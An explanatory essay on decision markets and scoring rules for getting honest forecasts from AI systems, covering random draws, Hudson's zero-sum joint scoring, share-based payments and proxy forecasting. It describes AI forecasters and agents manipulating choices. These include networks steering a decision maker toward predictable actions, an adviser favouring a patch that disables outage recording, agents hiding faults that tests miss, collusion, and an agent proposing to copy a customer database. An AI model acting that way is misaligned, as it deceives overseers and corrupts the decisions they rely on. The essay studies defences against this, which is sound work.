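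Choosing at random is dangerous when some of the proposed actions could do serious harm. Suppose an AI agent proposes to copy the customer database to an unknown server, and the traders put the chance that this is harmless at 1%. To pay them for the warning, the company would have to carry out the proposal some of the time, with no way to stop it. The company would be right to refuse, and the traders could reasonably expect it to.

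An agent can also improve its odds by making many proposals. If each rejected proposal has a 5% chance of going ahead, 14 attempts give the agent better than even odds that at least one will. With a 0.1% chance, this takes 693 attempts, which may not be many for software. If the company draws from a list with equal chances, the agent can make an action more likely to be drawn by listing it several times in slightly different forms.

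### Contracts that pay 1/d

Several later designs keep the lottery and change who bears the risk. In the original scheme, both sides may owe money after the draw. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) uses contracts that traders pay for in advance. If the company draws an action that had chance φ (the d of the earlier formulas), each winning contract on that action pays 1/φ dollars. Every other contract pays nothing, including those on actions the company didn't draw. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that the average profit is the same as under divided scores.

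To raise B's price from 0.20 to 0.75, a trader buys 248 success contracts for $116. If B has a 5% chance of being drawn, each contract pays $20 when the company draws B and the server stays up. The trader could also raise the price to 0.75 by selling the company 248 failure contracts for $132, and would owe $20 on each if the company drew B and an outage followed. The table shows the trader's profit in each case.

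| How the trader moves B's price | B not drawn (95%) | B drawn, no outage (3.75%) | B drawn, outage (1.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided score | $0 | +$2,644 | −$2,326 |
| Buying success contracts | −$116 | +$4,853 | −$116 |
| Selling failure contracts | +$132 | +$132 | −$4,838 |

All three rows average $70. A buyer can't lose more than it has paid, so small traders can take part and nobody has to collect debts. But the company's possible loss becomes unlimited. A trader can buy 1,000 success and 1,000 failure contracts on B at once for a total of $1,000, which leaves the price unchanged and pays $20,000 whenever the company draws B. If traders may only sell, the company knows its maximum cost in advance, and the traders carry the risk.

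### Insurance and a thousand markets

The company could also pass the risk on to an insurer. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang 2020) describes one that charges an amount I and pays out I/φ if the company draws an action whose chance is φ. If the company spends the buyer's $116 on such a policy for B, it receives $2,326 when it draws B, and owes at most $2,644 of its own money. A $248 policy would pay out the full $4,970 that the contracts could cost, so this trade could never cost the company more than $132 in total. Wang and Pfeiffer expect that a real insurer would also want a fee.

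*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* estimates that this fee would be very low. It imagines a company that wants to spend $10,000 on attracting traders to a market that settles only 0.1% of the time. The company would offer a $10 million subsidy and get it back 99.9% of the time. An insurer might take over the obligation for about $10,010. A commenter objected that this was far too little for tying up $10 million. The author replied that an insurer with a million such clients could use everyone's fees to pay for the few whose markets settled, and would earn $10 million on average.

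The reply understates the risk. Out of a million independent markets, about 1,000 would settle, but that number would typically vary by about 32 in either direction. At $10 million each, the insurer's payouts would vary by about $316 million, over 30 times the expected profit. The insurer would lose money nearly half the time, so a realistic fee would be well above $10.

Another commenter found a way to do without the insurer. The company runs 1,000 markets on different questions and announces that it will void all but one, chosen at random. In that one, it takes a random action and settles the bets. The company therefore pays exactly one $10 million subsidy, the same total as $10,000 for each market. Traders can use the same money in all 1,000 markets because they can lose it in only one. The scheme requires 1,000 decisions ready at the same time, which a company with many AI agents might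 have.

Critics in the same discussion argue that manipulation becomes cheap if almost every bet ends in a refund. The author replies that the larger subsidy makes everyone bet 1,000 times as much, so on average a manipulator loses as much on a false price as in a normal market, and traders who correct it earn as much. This is right if honest traders can get 1,000 times the money. If they can't, a rich trader can hold a false price for a long time before a bet settles.

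### A real market and some simulated ones

Researchers have run at least one decision market of this kind. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, let 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. The organisers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the other 17. A winning share paid one token for the 24 studies chosen by price and 8.5 tokens (17/2) for the 2 chosen at random.

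Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 lowest-priced and neither of the two chosen at random. The prices were correlated with the results (0.51), but a simple survey of the same people did almost as well (0.48). The organisers ran no market without the random draw, so the experiment can't show how much the draw contributed to honesty. Repeating two extra studies costs some money but harms nobody, so the traders had no reason to doubt that the organisers would carry out the draw as promised.

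*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates a choice between two urns to see what software traders would learn. Two-thirds of the balls are red in a good urn and one-third in a bad one. Each trader draws one ball, keeps its colour secret, and revises the previous trader's forecast. The traders start with random strategies and gradually adjust them to raise their scores.

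In the first set of simulations, the decision maker chose the favoured urn 90% of the time and the other urn 10%, and divided the scores accordingly. With 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, the final forecasts came close to the best possible and were as good as those of a single agent that saw all the balls. As the groups grew, they needed no more training, but the single agent did. The decision maker still picked good urns less often than an ideal one would, because 10% of draws went to the less favoured urn.

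Under the max rule, with one agent drawing one ball, most agents became honest even though lying would have earned them more. Some learned to understate the other urn after drawing a red ball. None learned the matching lie for a blue ball. That lie is profitable only if it is large enough to change the decision, and smaller versions lose money, so an agent that improves by small steps never finds it.

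With three agents under the max rule, the first learned to make forecasts that were too high for both urns and took most of the reward, and the other two corrected its forecasts. One likely reason is the selection effect that raised the price of the trick coin. A forecast for an urn counts only if the decision maker picks that urn, which tends to happen when later agents have drawn red balls from it, so a high early forecast is more accurate in the cases that count.

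The final forecasts were about as accurate under the max rule as with the random draw, so in this small setup the repair made the agents' pay fairer but didn't improve the decisions. This is weak evidence against the repair, because each agent was a simple formula with 12 adjustable numbers that could only find a profitable lie through small adjustments, whereas a language model might work one out in advance.

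### Where the repair works

Other mechanisms also use the division by d. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024), for example, uses it in a scheme that combines people's preferences over public projects with forecasts of what each project would achieve. Whether an organisation should use the division depends mainly on how bad the worst action in the draw could be.

Choosing at random suits a decision that the company makes many times between acceptable options. If the company has 1,000 similar servers, it can install patch B on 50 of them, chosen at random, and patch A on the rest. The honest trader's $70 bet then depends on the average of 50 results. If outages on different servers are independent, the trader's profit will usually be between $55 and $85. Even if B fails on all 50, the trader loses only $116. The company's promise to choose at random is also easy to believe,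 because the company has its own reasons to want to know how B performs.

Choosing at random suits one-off decisions much less well, because nobody can check the odds afterwards and the decision depends on a single draw. It also works only for actions that the decision maker controls. A commenter who feared a lawsuit from Apple could not make Apple choose at random whether to sue. Similarly, a company can choose at random whether to submit a patch to a regulator, but not whether the regulator approves it.

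If an action could do irreversible damage, such as giving an AI agent control of the company's backups, even a tiny chance of choosing it at random may be too high. The company can rule out such actions and choose at random only among the rest. But then bets on the excluded actions never settle, so the market gives traders no reason to forecast their results honestly, and the company needs another way to decide which actions to exclude.

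## Scoring AI forecasters against each other

A random draw makes traders honest only about actions that the company is prepared to carry out, and it requires very large payments when an action is unlikely to be drawn. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) describes an alternative for AI systems that doesn't need a draw. The company asks two or more AI forecasters the same questions and pays each one its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. This is called zero-sum scoring because the payments always add up to zero. If all the forecasters know the same things, none of them gains by steering the company's choice, and the company can always take the best action.

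### Forecasts that change what they predict

Hudson started from a more general problem called performative prediction, in which making a prediction affects the outcome. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A forecaster that maximises its accuracy score will predict exactly 70%, which is only 20 points off because the patient then gets no extra care.

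When a forecast influences the outcome it predicts, several different forecasts can be self-fulfilling, meaning that each would be correct if published. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and whose readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be self-fulfilling. A symmetric scoring rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, so the AI has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never self-fulfilling. Errors of more than 5–10% were common in their simulations.

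Accuracy alone is therefore a poor goal. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them, but that these predictions are often undesirable. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance, so that it cannot choose among self-fulfilling answers.

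Hudson instead asks for a separate forecast for each possible response. The hospital would ask for the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it. The forecast can affect the patient only through the hospital's response, so a forecast that takes the response as given can't change its own outcome. But a single forecaster can still steer the hospital's choice, as it could the company's choice of patch. It can truthfully report a 90% chance of death without extra care and falsely report a higher chance with it, so that the hospital withholds the care and the outcome is easier to predict.

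### Paying the difference between scores

Suppose n forecasters each report a probability for every action. If the company takes action a and outcome o follows, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = sₒ(rᵢₐ) − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ sₒ(rⱼₐ)

Here rᵢₐ is forecaster i's report for action a, s is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, and the sum covers all the other forecasters. With two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the other's.

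A forecaster can't change the score that the company subtracts from its own, so once the action is settled, it does best if it reported its true belief about that action. It also gains nothing by favoring a predictable action or by making the outcome harder to predict, because predictability affects both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged.

In the earlier example of a lying expert, action X succeeds with probability 0.50 and action Y with probability 0.25. The expert gains by reporting 0.20 for X so that the decision maker takes Y. The table shows this lie and a lie in favour of Y, using the same logarithmic score, but with two forecasters who both know the true probabilities. When they disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the higher number.

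| False reports | Action taken | Forecaster 1's score | Forecaster 2's score | Forecaster 1's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0 |
| Both put X at 0.20 | Y | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0 |
| Only forecaster 1 puts X at 0.20 | X | 0.602 | 0.699 | −0.097 |
| Both put Y at 0.60 | Y | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0 |
| Only forecaster 1 puts Y at 0.60 | Y | 0.646 | 0.756 | −0.110 |

If both forecasters tell the same lie, the decision maker takes the worse action but neither forecaster earns anything. Either one can then profit by telling the truth.

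### Why the best action always wins

Hudson's main theorem applies this reasoning to equilibria with any number of actions and forecasters. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. The proof first shows that every forecaster's expected score is zero in every equilibrium. With two forecasters, this is true because either can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other, and their scores add up to zero.

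Suppose, in some equilibrium, a forecaster rates an action above the true value of the best action. The company will then take an action that somebody has overrated in this way. Another forecaster can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the company still acts on the higher forecast. The honest forecaster expects to earn more than zero, so the original forecasts were not an equilibrium.

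If one forecaster underrates the best action, another can report its true value. The company then believes the higher report and takes the action, since no other action has a higher forecast. The honest forecaster again expects to earn more than zero. So in every equilibrium, all the forecasters tell the truth about the best action and the company takes it.

The forecasts for the other actions are less reliable. Nobody tests them, so honesty about them neither raises nor lowers a forecaster's pay, and only large lies are risky. Suppose patch A's true chance of success is 0.80 and patch B's is 0.75, and forecaster 1 puts B at 0.40. Forecaster 2 can put B at 0.81, which makes the company install B, and wins because 0.81 is closer than 0.40 to B's true chance. Under the quadratic rule, a report on B is therefore safe only if it is within about 5 points of its true chance. If that chance were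 0.30, any report from 0 to 0.80 would be safe. The company therefore gets good forecasts for options nearly as good as A, but learns little about bad options except that they are worse than A.

If the company believes the higher forecast, the blocking bet also fails, because one honest forecaster is enough to get a good patch installed. But when forecasters disagree, the company has to ignore the more pessimistic one, and Hudson accepts that a decision maker may not want to discard half of the information.

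With two forecasters, a company that maximises expected value can average their forecasts instead. Suppose forecaster 1 puts A at 0.05 and B at 0.75. Forecaster 2 can report A honestly at 0.80 and claim that B has no chance. The averages are then about 0.43 for A and 0.38 for B, so the company installs A and forecaster 2 wins. Averaging can fail with three forecasters. If two of them put A at 0.05 and B at 0.75, the third can't get A installed even by putting A at 1 and B at 0, because the averages are then about 0.37 for A and 0.50 for B.

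Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that always leads to the best action, whatever the decision maker's preferences, must be zero-sum, apart from an added amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Developers therefore shouldn't expect ordinary training for accuracy to produce honest conditional forecasts. The restriction to symmetric rules matters because these rules don't require the company to put a value on every possible outcome in advance.

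The formula predates Hudson's work. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) calls it the Kilgour–Gerchak competitive scoring rule, and *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a similar uniqueness theorem from 2008 for betting pools that pay out exactly what they take in. Hudson's contribution was to apply the formula to forecasts used to choose an action.

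### Searching through many actions

Performative prediction returns when the actions being asked about are described vaguely. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecaster can predict a disappointing meal, which leads the diner to order something cheap and makes the prediction come true. The diner should therefore ask about each dish at each restaurant, but that list can be very long.

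A company can choose among 1,024 options with ten comparisons, so forecasters don't need to go through the whole list. The company splits the options into two halves, asks what would happen if it chose from each half, keeps the better half and repeats until one option is left. Forecasters can work backwards from the last comparison, where the better option wins, so they judge each half by its best option.

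Hudson also gives a shortcut, in which one forecaster is first scored with an ordinary scoring rule on predicting which option the company will choose. The company then makes a single comparison between that option and "any of the others". The shortcut relies on forecasters that can work out the result of the whole search before it begins.

### Leaving dangerous actions out of the draw

Sometimes the company also needs honest forecasts for actions it probably won't take, for example to train another AI system to make better proposals. It can get them by always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. A forecaster then risks being caught in any lie, and Hudson proves that honesty about every action becomes strictly best. But the rule is useless in practice, because the company might have to carry out a destructive action if one forecaster put its chance of going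 well at 0.010 and the other put it at 0.011.

A random draw works better, and it can exclude dangerous actions. Suppose there is a third patch, C, which will almost certainly wipe the customer database. The company considers only patches with a forecast of at least 0.70. It installs the favourite 95% of the time and divides the other 5% among the other acceptable patches. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the forecasters tell the truth about every patch that has some chance of being drawn, which here means A and B. The company also gives each patch the same chance as it would if it knew the truth, so it never installs C.

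The forecasters can't keep B out of the draw by both putting it at 0.10, because either could report 0.75, which would put B back in the draw, and earn money from the other's mistake whenever the company drew B. They also can't bring C in by both putting it at 0.90, because either could profit by reporting C's true chance.

The theorem requires the draw to follow three sensible rules. Improving the forecast for a patch must not remove that patch from the draw, and worsening it must not remove any other patch. Changing the forecast for a patch that stays excluded must not affect the other patches' odds of being drawn.

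With this draw, the company only has to promise to choose at random among patches it finds acceptable, so it never has to promise to install C. It also doesn't have to multiply the payments for B by 20, because in equilibrium the forecasters expect to earn zero from every patch in the draw and so don't care which one the company picks. But if both forecasters wrongly believe that C is safe, the company may install it.

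### Experiments with small networks

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on an artificial problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences took the most favourable forecast for each action, then picked an action at random, with higher odds for actions that looked better.

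Hudson trained other networks to forecast the outcomes. The training signal included the effect of each forecast on the decision maker's choice, so the networks had a direct incentive to manipulate that choice. In one zero-sum version, a network competed with a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In another, Hudson used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same network.

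Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became very accurate about the action taken because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With either zero-sum version, accuracy kept rising on both measures and the decision maker did better. The differences were statistically significant, but Hudson shows the results only as curves and gives no figures for the size of the gains.

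A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared zero-sum training with a simpler remedy, which removed the forecast's effect on the choice from the training signal. Competing with an identical copy worked about as well as the simpler remedy, because the two change a network in nearly the same way. The dropout version removed more of the manipulation and did so faster, though its advantage was significant over the simpler remedy but not over the identical copy. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because they reward the more accurate forecaster for getting the disputed action chosen.

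The results changed little when the decision maker averaged the forecasts, when Hudson used the Brier score or more than two forecasts, or when the networks first trained on historical data. They also held when the decision maker drew only from the better half of the actions. This last check matters because in the main experiments the decision maker might take any of the actions, which already gives forecasters some reason to be honest.

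These networks only made small adjustments in whatever direction raised their score. In the forum post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson puts more weight on the theorems, which are meant for models that pursue goals more deliberately than models did at the time.

### Forecasters who know different things

The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that forecaster 1 knows that patch A has a 0.80 chance and patch B a 0.75 chance, while forecaster 2 is right about A but puts B at 0.20. If forecaster 1 is honest, the company installs A and neither forecaster earns anything. If forecaster 1 puts B at 0.81, the company installs B, and under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, forecaster 1 earns about $69 on average from forecaster 2's mistake. A trader could earn as much by overstating B in the ordinary decision market, where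 the profit comes from a wrong opening price.

A forecaster's warning can also be ignored or go unrewarded. Suppose forecaster 1 finds a fault that lowers A's chance to 0.60, while forecaster 2 still puts it at 0.80. Both put B at 0.75. If the company uses the higher number for A, it installs A despite the warning. If it uses the average, A drops to 0.70 and the company installs B, but forecaster 1 earns nothing because the two agree about B. If forecaster 1 instead put A at 0.71, the average would be 0.755, the company would install A, and forecaster 1 would earn about $8.

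Private information also changes what a forecaster should honestly report. The company's choice of an action reveals something about the other forecasters' reports, so a forecaster does best by reporting an action's chance of success given that the company chooses it. The same kind of selection raised the price of the trick coin.

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that works when forecasters have private information. *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, the Manifund page where Hudson reported to the project's funders, lists this as the only result Hudson hoped for and didn't get. Hudson now thinks such a rule is unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions, although private information made no difference in the toy experiments. Hudson conjectures that forecasters who repeatedly publish their forecasts could come to share all their information, but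 it is hard to show that they wouldn't mislead each other in early rounds to profit later.

Using two copies of one model avoids private information, but if a copy reasons that the other will match whatever it reports, it expects to earn zero from any report and has no reason to be honest. To have an incentive to be honest, each copy has to treat the other's report as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends, and nobody knows how to ensure that a model reasons this way.

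*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) pays language models with different beliefs in a similar way. Each model stakes a wager and receives that wager multiplied by the difference between its score and the wager-weighted average score. This rewards honest forecasts of an event, but it doesn't address forecasts used to choose an action, so Hudson's question remains open.

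*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also notes that under this kind of wagering, a forecaster who knows nothing about the question can make a riskless profit when others disagree, by reporting an aggregate of their forecasts. Suppose two forecasters report 0.60 and 0.90, and a third sees this and reports 0.75. Under Hudson's formula with the quadratic rule and b = 1, the third earns 0.045 whatever happens. The company can prevent this by keeping reports secret until all are submitted, but Hudson's conjecture about sharing information relies on public forecasts.

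Zero-sum scoring removes only the stake in the decision that forecasters get from their scores. A forecaster that would benefit from patch B in some other way still has a reason to promote it, and forecasters may agree to lie. A commenter on Hudson's post also asked about forecasters that can act to make their predictions come true. For example, if everyone expects Bob to become president, one forecaster could predict that Alice will win and bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson replied that a predictive model can by default only make predictions. An AI agent that can send messages or run code can also try to influence the outcome.

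### Why the market can't have a subsidy

An automated market maker usually expects to lose money, and this loss is the subsidy with which the decision maker pays for information. The subsidy is incompatible with zero-sum scoring. A subsidised market is like a contest in which one contestant, the market maker, always reports the opening prices and pays for its mistakes. If those prices are less accurate for patch B than for patch A, traders want the company to install B because they can earn more by correcting them. Removing the subsidy removes that incentive, but it also removes the traders' main source of profit.

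Rational traders might then stay away, because in equilibrium they expect to earn nothing and studying a patch takes time. A trader could profit only at the expense of another trader, who would have the same reason to refuse the bet. The company could pay everyone a fixed fee without affecting their incentives, but the fee would reward them for taking part rather than for finding anything out. A forecaster earns more than the fee only when it knows something the others don't, and then the theorem no longer guarantees honesty.

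AI models in training can't decline to take part. Their score is a number the developer uses to adjust them, not a payment they can reject as too small. Even if the average score is zero, training favours changes that make a model more accurate than its opponent. The developer pays for the information by paying for the training. Hudson sees little need for a market in this case, since a company that can get honest conditional forecasts could simply ask the forecasters.

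The developer still has to train on decisions that the forecasts can influence, because a model trained only on historical data never gets a chance to manipulate anything. Having people make all these decisions would probably cost too much, so Hudson suggests simulating them, with simple AI systems as the decision makers. A model might learn to be honest only in those simulations. Hudson thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural lesson, but the experiments did not test whether models learn it.

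## Paying for results, or scoring against another forecast

A company that wants to install the better patch every time can also reward an adviser when the patch works, or score forecasters on something that doesn't depend on which patch it installs. Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, gives the example of a doctor choosing between two treatments, where it would seem unethical to give a patient the one that the forecasts rate lower just to keep the forecasters honest.

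### Paying more for success

An expert with a symmetric score may promote a worse action because its result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm's remedy for a single expert is a score that pays more, on average, for actions that are more likely to succeed. Suppose an honest expert should expect to earn G(p) = p² when the chosen action has a chance p of success. The payments that achieve this are

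- after a success: G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) = p² + 2p(1 − p) = 1 − (1 − p)²
- after a failure: G(p) − pG′(p) = p² − 2p² = −p²

An expert who believes p and reports it honestly expects a payment of p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p². An expert who believes p but reports r expects p² − (r − p)², so a false report about the chosen action lowers the expected payment.

In the earlier example, the expert knew that the first action had a 0.50 chance of success and the second a 0.25 chance. The table compares the logarithmic score from that example with the new score.

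| Reports for the two actions | Action taken | Average logarithmic score | Average asymmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 (honest) | First | 0.699 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | Second | 0.756 | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | Second | 0.646 | −0.06 |

The lie that raised the expert's pay by 8% now cuts it by three quarters. The expert still gets no reward for being accurate about the second action.

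The remedy fails in a market because a market pays each trader the score of their forecast minus the score of the previous one. The subtraction cancels the p² that made the expert prefer good actions and leaves only the reward for correcting a wrong price. The trader who profited from overstating patch B in the earlier example was paid by this same score, at half the size.

### Asking for a recommendation

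Since the expert's report on the rejected action is unreliable, the company could ask only for a recommended action and a forecast of its result. Chen and colleagues worked out when a payment rule can get an expert to recommend the action that the company would choose if it knew what the expert knows. Apart from a technical condition, such a rule exists exactly when some convex function G ranks the possible forecasts in the same order as the company does. The company follows the recommendation and builds the payments from G, as above. The expert then expects to earn G(p), so it recommends the action with the highest G(p). If G is strictly convex, the expert also does best by forecasting that action's result honestly.

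A company that maximises expected value always meets the condition. A company that preferred a 50% chance of success to both certain success and certain failure would not meet it, because a convex curve can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Chen and colleagues left open how to combine advice from several experts and credit each one for its contribution.

### Selling the adviser shares in the result

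The simplest payment for a recommendation is a fixed share of the profit. It gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best action, but doesn't reveal how good the adviser thinks that action is. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that every payment rule that rewards honest recommendations and forecasts, apart from edge cases, amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision maker's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the decision maker. If the price of a share rises as the adviser buys more, the adviser stops buying when the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, which reveals its estimate.

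Suppose a share pays $1 if the server runs for 30 days without an outage. The first share is almost free, and each further share costs half a cent more than the last. An adviser who recommends patch A and gives it a 0.80 chance of success buys 160 shares for about $64, because any more would cost over 80 cents each. It makes $96 if the patch succeeds and loses $64 if there is an outage, which averages to a $64 profit. If it recommended patch B, which it gives a 0.75 chance, it would buy 150 shares and make about $56 on average, so it recommends A. These payments are Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score multiplied by 100. The price list must be the same for both patches, or the adviser might recommend the one with cheaper shares.

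The company can't use such a contract to buy more detailed forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment rule can strictly reward an honest report of the recommended action's expected utility, but of nothing else about its outcome. An adviser paid in shares therefore has no financial reason to mention that a patch with a good average result also has a 1% chance of wiping the database. Scoring the whole forecast instead can lead the adviser to recommend a bad action. Suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad one.

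### Several advisers with shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the scheme to several experts who start from the same background beliefs but hold different evidence. Each expert reports its evidence and what it would recommend for every possible set of reports from the others. The company combines these answers, follows the majority and pays everyone in shares. Each expert does best by being honest if the others are honest too.

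This corrects a flaw in the ordinary decision market, which pays nothing for an honest warning that changes the decision. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares and finds a fault that lowers patch A's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.60, while patch B's chance is 0.75. If the agent stays silent, the company installs A and the shares pay $60 on average. If it reports the fault, the company installs B and the shares pay $75 on average.

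The agent must not be able to sell shares short, even though betting against a bad patch is the natural way to expose it in a market. Here, an agent that had sold short would profit from an outage, so it would gain by getting a bad patch installed.

The drawback is that pay no longer reflects what each agent contributes. An agent that found nothing also collects $75 on its 100 shares. If one check in ten finds a fault like this, checking is worth only $1.50 on average to an agent with 100 shares, so it will skip any check that costs more. Oesterheld and Conitzer see only one way to pay more for useful information, which is to set each expert's number of shares in advance according to how much the company would pay to learn what that expert knows.

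### The price of paying for results

To pay for good results, the company has to define and measure them. For an AI system with broad powers, that is the hard part of alignment. If the company could express everything it values as a single number, it could train an AI system to maximise that number and would have little need for an adviser.

The task is somewhat easier than this suggests, because the company only has to value the outcome that happens, and can do so afterward. But the adviser then profits from anything that raises the company's valuation. Suppose patch C has a 0.60 chance of keeping the server up, but also disables the program that records outages. No outages will be recorded that month, so recommending C earns the adviser $100 on average, compared with $64 for A. Forecasters under Hudson's zero-sum scoring don't gain from C in this way, and the company can ask them separately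 about recorded outages and customer complaints, then weigh the answers itself.

The company also can't tell from shares which of two AI advisers knows more. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem with one agent that makes the decisions and a rival that names the action it would have taken. An observer sees only the results of the actions taken, scores each round, and uses the average score to judge which agent is better informed. Both agents care only about winning this comparison. If they choose at the same time, the observer can design a score that identifies the better-informed agent in the long run. If one can react to the other's choice, no score works in general.

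Comparing agents this way harms the decisions even when it identifies the better agent. With two possible actions, no score of this kind can identify the better agent and also guarantee more than half the welfare that the best decisions would achieve. Choosing at random already achieves half. A company that keeps whichever agent has the better record may therefore encourage both to make poor decisions.

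### Forecasting a private test

The company can also keep its choice deterministic by scoring forecasts against something the choice can't affect. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) have the agents forecast a proxy, which is evidence that correlates with the outcome and that the company can check whatever it decides. In the simplest version, the proxy is the company's own private evidence.

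Suppose each patch is equally likely to be good or bad. The company has secretly tested one of them, and the test is right two times in three. Two agents each have evidence about one patch, and that evidence is as reliable as the test. The agents take turns forecasting the probability that the company's test would be favourable for each patch. One round might go as follows.

1. Agent 1 has favourable evidence about patch A, so it puts the chance that A is good at 2/3. The chance of a favourable test is then 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, and it raises the forecast for A from 0.50 to 0.56.
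2. Agent 2 has favourable evidence about patch B. It leaves A's forecast alone and raises B's from 0.50 to 0.56.
3. The company looks at its test, which was of patch A and was unfavourable. This cancels agent 1's evidence, so A's chance of being good is back to 0.50, while B's is 0.67.
4. The company installs B. It can pay the agents immediately, without waiting 30 days.

Under the quadratic rule with b = 100, agent 1 loses $11.73 because its forecast moved away from the test result. If the test had been favourable, it would have made $10.49. Given its evidence, it expects to earn 62 cents whenever the company has tested A. Agent 2 earns nothing this time because the company didn't test B. Neither agent's pay depends on which patch the company installs, so neither gains by steering the choice. (The example in Wang and Pfeiffer's paper has the agents report 0.67, but that is the chance that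 the patch is good. The chance of a favourable signal is 5/9.)

If a patch has a chance q of being good, its chance of passing this test is 1/3 + q/3, so every honest forecast lies between 0.33 and 0.67, and the company has to convert it back to q before using it. The conversion triples any error in the forecast. The test also weakens the agents' incentives. Agent 1's expected payment would have been $5.56, nine times as much, if it had been scored directly on whether A was good. If the agents know which patch the company tested, they have no reason to be honest about the other.

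A company without a test of its own can use an agent's evidence as the proxy. In one variant, it pays a single adviser a share of the profit for its evidence, and the other agents forecast the adviser's report. In another, it asks two agents for their evidence and rewards them for agreeing. Since they could agree by always giving the same answer, the company uses their answers on earlier tasks to penalise agreement unrelated to the evidence. The company doesn't need to observe any outcome in this second variant. Both variants fail if the agents who supply the proxy collude with those who forecast it.

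Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the version with a private signal, using three learning agents and two actions. The agents' forecasts stabilized after about 5 million rounds. By then, the simulated company was choosing successful actions as often as a program that could see everyone's evidence. But the company was also a learning program, and it learned how the forecasts related to success by choosing actions at random, with better odds for those it preferred. It could stop choosing randomly once it knew this relationship. A real company that didn't know it might have to try some unpromising patches first.

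The simulation also assumed that everyone's evidence was equally reliable and that all errors were independent. In oversight, the company most needs to hear about faults that its own tests miss, and proxy forecasting rewards agents for leaving these faults out of their forecasts. Suppose an agent knows that patch B leaks memory slowly and has only a 30% chance of lasting 30 days. If the company's test runs for one hour and B has a 95% chance of passing it, the agent scores best by forecasting 95%.

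### Backing policies with money

In the blocking bet, a trader keeps a good action from being tried and gets its stake back. Paul Christiano suggested a different way to address this, in which investors would put money behind actions instead of betting on their results. The company would pick an action at random, with probability proportional to the money behind it, whereas the other three schemes choose deterministically. If the result fell short of the best possible one, the backers of that action would pay a tax to the backers of the others. The idea comes from EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices where only the chosen option's result is seen.

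Christiano gave no formula for the tax, and some formulas take money from the backers of the better patch. Suppose investors put $600 behind patch A, which has a 20% chance of an outage, and $400 behind patch B, which has a 25% chance. The company installs A with probability 0.60. If the tax after an outage is always $50, A's backers pay $6 on average and receive $5 from the tax on B's backers, so they lose money although A is the better patch. The company can fix this by multiplying the $50 by the share of the money behind the other patch. A's backers then owe $20 after an outage and B's owe $30. On average, A's backers pay $2.40 and receive $3, so money gradually moves towards the better patch.

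A trader who wants to block an action now has to risk money on an alternative, but a rich trader can do this for a long time. Suppose patch A has a 40% chance of causing an outage and patch B a 25% chance, and a trader puts $19,000 behind A against $1,000 behind B. With the corrected tax at the same rate (5% of all the money, times the share behind the other patch), the trader keeps B's chance of being installed at 5% and loses only about $7 per decision. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* warns that some randomised schemes turn into an "influence market", where the wealthy can buy policy.

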